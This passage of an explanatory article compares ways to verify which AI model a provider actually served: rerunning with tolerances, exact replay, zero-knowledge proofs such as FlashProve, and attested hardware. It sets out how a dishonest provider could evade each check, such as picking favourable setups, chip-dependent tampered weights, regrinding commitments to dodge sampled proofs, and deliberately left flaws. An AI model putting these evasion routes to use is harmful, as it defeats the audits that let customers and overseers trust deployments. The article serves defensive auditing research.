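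At Hawkeye's speed in bfloat16, the same audit would take about 16,000 Apple processors a whole day, or five processor-days per request. The comparison is harsh on Hawkeye, because Badash and colleagues hadn't optimised their program and a server processor is much more powerful. Still, the estimate of about 30 processors depends on a factor that nobody has measured. For now, emulation seems best suited to settling a few disputed answers, and an auditor who needs thousands of checks would do better to get the same chips as the provider.

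### Trade secrets and other chips

A provider who agrees to exact replay must disclose more than one who agrees to a tolerance. The auditor needs the provider's software and custom kernels as well as the weights, and a company may regard its kernels as trade secrets. In Xia and colleagues' audit, the auditor also sees the training data. Publishing only a hash of the software would stop the provider from changing it unnoticed, but the auditor needs the software itself to replay the computation. Both sides must also keep old versions of the software for as long as an audit is possible, since an update can change the results.

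A mismatch alone doesn't show that anything serious happened. An honest provider that logs the wrong software version may fail the check as completely as one that swapped the model. The auditor can still measure the size of the mismatch and try other likely setups before accusing the provider, but the provider's records have to be accurate in every detail.

All the replay and emulation tests described here used NVIDIA hardware. Other researchers have analysed the arithmetic of two generations of AMD chips in a similar way, so Cankaya expects the approach to carry over. Until someone shows that it does for a complete model, an auditor who insists on exact agreement may have to exclude providers that use non-NVIDIA chips.

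### Choosing among permitted setups

An exact match proves that a permitted setup would give the provider's answer. If the provider may run a request on several setups and choose which answer to report, it can pass with the one it prefers. Yuan and colleagues' tests showed that in bfloat16 it would often have several answers to choose from. Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

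This still leaves the provider much less room than a tolerance does. It has to take each setup's rounding as a whole, so it can't adjust thousands of numbers as it likes. Suppose a provider can choose among 1,000 setups, and their effects on the margin follow a bell curve whose typical size is the 0.063 nats that Cooper and colleagues measured between chips in bfloat16. The best setup would then move the margin by about 0.3 nats, or about 0.0001 nats in float32. By comparison, the informed provider in TAO's trial moved the margin by about 0.8 nats in float32 on Qwen3-8B.

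The choice is more useful to the provider if it can be repeated for every token. Batch size allows this, because a server can delay requests or add dummy ones. The provider could then try to change the outcome of each near-tie between tokens separately. The choice is also dangerous if someone has tampered with the weights so that the model behaves differently on different chips. The provider could serve some customers from one chip and some from another, report each setup truthfully, and pass every exact audit.

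The remedy is to settle the setup before the provider sees the request. Xin and colleagues fix their kernel settings before deployment, and the provider in ReplayAudit commits to the training settings before the first step. If a provider has several kinds of chip, a random rule it can't influence could assign each request to one of them.

Batch-invariant kernels prevent a provider from changing the outputs by choosing the batch size. But as Cankaya points out, an auditor can then no longer tell from the outputs alone how many requests the machine was processing. An auditor who cares about that number, as an inspector under an arms-control agreement might, could require kernels whose results depend on batch size. Since different batch sizes sometimes give identical results, the auditor would also need records of whole batches.

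## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Tolerances and exact replay both require the auditor to rerun the model. Two other methods don't, so the auditor doesn't have to compare two sets of numbers that may differ because of rounding. In one, the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that a stated computation on the committed weights produced the answer. In the other, the provider runs the model on hardware that signs a statement of which code is running.

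### How a proof works

A succinct proof lets an auditor check a computation with less work than repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof also hides private inputs, so the provider can keep its weights secret. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues (2026), in *Spain*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The two sides translate the computation into equations. For example, (x² − 4) × y − 2 becomes a = x × x − 4 and b = a × y − 2.
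2. The provider runs the computation and commits to every value in it. If x is 3 and y is −1, then a is 5 and the output b is −7.
3. The provider proves that the committed values satisfy every equation. It can't claim an output of −6 without breaking one of them.

A large model needs too many equations for an auditor to check one by one, so the proof system encodes the values as a polynomial and tests it at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so testing at a random point from an enormous range will almost certainly reveal even a single false value.

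### Why most proofs use integers

The equations use a finite field, typically the whole numbers below some large prime, where results wrap around at the prime. If the prime is 7, then 2 ÷ 5 is 6, because 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The ordinary answer, 0.4, can't be determined from the 6 alone.

A finite field also has no built-in way to tell which of two numbers is larger. To compare two 32-bit numbers, a typical translation adds 32 variables, one for each bit of their difference, and 33 equations. Every floating-point addition requires this kind of work, because it involves aligning exponents and rounding. Integer additions and multiplications translate directly, as long as the results stay below the prime.

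Developers therefore usually convert the model to integers before proving anything about it. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, as in the fixed-point networks described earlier, so the auditor doesn't need to allow for differences between chips. But the proof applies to the quantised model, which may give different answers from the original.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's answers. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. They converted a public 4-bit version of the model to integers.

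The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After answering a request, the provider recomputes it on separate hardware and records every operation, including matrix multiplications and rounding steps. The proof shows that these operations used the committed weights, that the router chose the right experts, and that the returned token had the highest score. It hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture.

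*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, gives the most detailed account of the tests. Each request had a window of 1,024 tokens. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token. A further test checked every token of the reply and took no measurably longer, so a provider would save little time by proving only the first.

A single H100 took about 58 seconds to produce one proof and 223 seconds to produce 24 together, or 9.3 seconds each. The widely reported speed of 110 tokens per second is based on every token in the window, including the prompt. When the proofs covered whole replies, the speed was about 39 reply tokens per second.

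Proving the batch of 24 took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same requests with vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the highest load tested. The comparison is with vLLM's prefill stage, in which the model reads a text in a single pass. Writing a text takes longer than reading it, so the overhead would be smaller relative to the total GPU time for generating a long answer. The customer downloads a proof of about 19 megabytes and checks it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

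An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove a pass over 1,000 tokens of the same model. Its proof took 17.7 hours to check and filled 93.6 gigabytes, a size that would have made it nearly unusable for a customer. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine and proved a somewhat different task, so the gap between the two systems overstates how much the method improved.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from Attestable, an Israeli security company, for the Gemma 4 31B model. Attestable reported 53 tokens per second on a single text of 16,000 tokens, using one H100 as FlashProve did, and its verifier took less than a second. It did not publish the total proving time or the memory required.

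Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic's description of the work as "intermediate progress". Its stated limitations are substantial:

- **Length.** The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, while leading models accept hundreds of thousands or more.
- **Choice of tokens.** It covers only greedy decoding, but many services choose tokens partly at random.
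- **Delay.** The proof arrives after the answer. A customer may act on a tampered answer before finding out, and can't recall secrets that the answer has already leaked.
- **Software.** The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It has not proved that the fast programs match that protocol. Nor has it formally proved that the weights stay hidden when the provider proves requests in batches, which the best speeds depend on.

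A bug in the verifier would matter most to an auditor, because it might let a false proof pass. FlashProve includes a slower verifier written in Lean, and Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. An auditor could use the slower one for important disputes.

### Whether integers settle the tolerance question

Integer arithmetic prevents the provider from exploiting rounding differences if the provider actually serves the integer model. The proof then covers the computation that produced the customer's answer, and it fails if even one token is altered. The customer still has to decide whether the integer model is a good enough substitute for the original, but can test this once, in advance. The provider can't use the difference between the two models to alter particular answers.

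Serving the integer model also removes the danger, described earlier, of weights that behave differently on different chips.

But a provider may prefer to serve a floating-point model, which existing GPU software runs quickly, and prove the integer version afterwards. The two versions will sometimes give different answers. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model gave a cooking time of 7 minutes and the integer model gave 8. An auditor who sees such a mismatch has to work out whether the conversion caused it or someone tampered with the answer, and so still has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate.

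The gap between the integer and floating-point versions of a model can be much larger than ordinary rounding differences. In early experiments for *Seal, Then Sample*, TinyLlama produced nonsense after conversion to integers because only 12 bits were left for the running values passed between layers. Allowing about 24 bits fixed this, but the two versions still agreed on the most likely next token at only 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard test text.

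A 15% disagreement rate is about 50 times the 0.3% estimated earlier for tokens that flip when a bfloat16 model moves to another GPU. The comparison is rough, since a model often predicts someone else's text with less confidence than its own. But if an auditor excused mismatches at that rate, a provider could change many tokens in a long answer and blame the conversion.

The conversion also affects safety testing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) suggests using proofs to show whether the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested. This works only if the evaluators tested the integer version. If they tested the floating-point original, the proof covers a different model from the one they tested. If the provider serves the original, its answers may still depend on the chip.

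### Proving that each operation is nearly right

DeStefano and colleagues try to avoid the conversion by building the error allowance into the proof. In the usual system, 2 ÷ 5 = z becomes the equation 5 × z − 2 = 0. Their system, Spain, requires only that

|5 × z − 2| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small agreed number. In float32, 2 ÷ 5 comes out as about 0.400000006, which leaves a remainder of 0.00000003. If ε is 0.0000001, this result passes, and so does any other z between 0.39999998 and 0.40000002.

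Spain needs only one or a few of these conditions for each arithmetic operation, instead of describing the rounding bit by bit. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that proving a computation usually slows it down by a factor of 100,000 to a million. They aimed for a factor of at most 1,000 and report reaching this for some kinds of computation. Their tests included GPT-2, an early language model, along with fluid simulations and other numerical programs.

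Spain guarantees that the output could have come from the agreed computation with every operation inside its error limit. For each program, the user has to show that the conditions enforce those limits and that an honest run can meet them. Spain is not zero-knowledge, so it isn't guaranteed to hide the weights.

For an auditor, the result resembles a very thorough check that allows errors up to theoretical limits. A dishonest provider can't exceed the limits anywhere, but may be able to choose errors within them that all push the answer the same way, as the simulated provider did in TAO's trial. Smaller limits would leave less room for this, but an honest provider would then have to recompute the answer more precisely than its GPU did the first time.

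### Proving only some layers

Another way to reduce the work of proving is to prove only part of the computation. The system in *Seal, Then Sample* divides a model into sections, commits the provider to the activations at every boundary, and only then chooses which sections to prove. It always includes the first and last sections, so the provider can't attach an unrelated prompt or answer to a valid calculation.

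In a test on Llama-2-70B, which had 163 sections, the system proved the first, the last and three random ones. The proof took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, and the verifier checked it in 46 seconds without the weights.

The proof guarantees the arithmetic only in those five sections, not in the other 158. If one of the 161 interior sections is false, a random draw of three has a 1.9% chance of including it. Proving 20 random sections raises this to 12.4%. With three sections at a time, an auditor would need about 160 independent draws to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. In a full proof, one false value affects the whole polynomial, but here a false section affects only itself and stays hidden unless the system selects it.

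The auditor also has to accept a single commitment for each request before supplying the random number that decides which sections are proved. If the provider can calculate the selection from its own commitment, it can make up a false record, see which sections it would have to prove, and try again until the selection misses the false ones. One attempt on GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if the system proved half the sections, a provider with two false ones would need only about four attempts, or 50 milliseconds.

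Even in the proved sections, the proof accepts a small range of results for the normalisation steps, and the paper does not show that every result in that range leads to the same token.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further by dropping the full proof. The provider commits to a record of the run and reveals only the entries along randomly chosen paths through it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included Llama-2-7B, but like other spot checks, it can miss a change outside those paths.

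### What attested hardware certifies

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips that can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code inside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how some providers use attestation. The customer checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint of published source code, then sends an encrypted prompt that only the protected machine can read. Public logs store the certificates, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

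The model runs once, in its usual number format, and nobody has to compare its activations with anything. If the protection works, a provider can't make the small coordinated changes that an audit with a tolerance might accept.

However, the signature certifies which code is running, not that each answer is correct. If the code loads whatever weights it finds on a disk, the certificate is the same for any model. The code therefore has to check the weights against a commitment. According to 智东西, the privacy company Tinfoil introduced such a scheme, Modelwrap, in February 2026.

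Anyone who relies on a certificate also has to trust the chip maker to keep its signing keys safe, refuse to sign false statements, and design chips that resist tampering by a provider with physical access to them. This may be acceptable to an ordinary customer, but it is harder to accept in an agreement between rival states, since the three companies Miller names are all American.

### Recent problems with providers

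Two incidents from November 2026 show that a protected machine can fail without any flaw in the chip. Attackers breached Phala, a company that offers only protected computing, through its monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected area. Miller reports that the affected server was running in a mode that developers use to bypass the protection. The hardware could have stopped the attack if Phala had been using it properly.

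At NEAR AI, the flaw was in SGLang, the software inside the protected machine. SGLang had an administrative route that could run incoming data as code, and NEAR AI had never set a password for it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got in through a second flaw, in the company's proxy, and ran malicious code. A certificate can correctly identify the approved software even while someone exploits a bug in it.

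Reviewers from another company, teemoon, had pointed out the missing password in August, but they did not notice that the route could run code or find the flaw in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, done in 2025, so volunteers do most of the checking.

Outsiders carried out these attacks, and the main worry was stolen data, not altered answers. But a dishonest provider could leave a similar flaw open on purpose and use it to change answers. If someone found the flaw, the provider could plausibly call it an accident.

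### Comparison with recomputation

| Method | Extra computation | Who needs the weights | What a dishonest provider can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a tolerance | About one more run per audited request | The auditor, or a protected processor that does the rerun | Coordinated changes within the tolerance |
| Exact replay | About one more run, on a matching setup | The auditor, who also needs the software | Choosing the most useful of the permitted setups |
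| Full proof of an integer model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time, for FlashProve | Only the provider | Serving a floating-point version and blaming the conversion for changed tokens |
| Attested hardware | No second run, but the provider needs suitable chips | Only the provider | Exploiting flaws in the approved code or the chip |

Proofs look more practical if the provider proves only a random sample of requests. Proving one request in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the GPU time for prefill. When the provider serves the integer model, a full proof exposes any changed token, so no changes go undetected because of a tolerance.

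With perfect detection, catching a provider who alters one request in a million takes 3 million audits. At 9.3 seconds per proof, proving that many requests would occupy about 320 H100s for a day. A large company could afford this, at least for requests short enough for FlashProve. Rerunning the same requests in one pass might take fewer than five H100s for a day, but even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce 30 false alarms alongside the three expected detections.

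Proofs and attested hardware are also better than recomputation for secrecy, because an outside auditor can use either without receiving the weights. A provider on attested hardware may still have to publish its serving code so that others can check what the certificate refers to. Recomputation can keep the weights private only with something like the protected processor in AFTUNE, which again requires trusting a chip maker.

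An auditor can also combine certificates with replay. A certificate could confirm the chip and software versions that exact replay depends on, and the protected code could log the batch sizes. The auditor could then replay a random sample of requests. If an attacker broke into the protected machine and changed an answer, the certificate might look normal, but a replay of that request would not match the changed answer.
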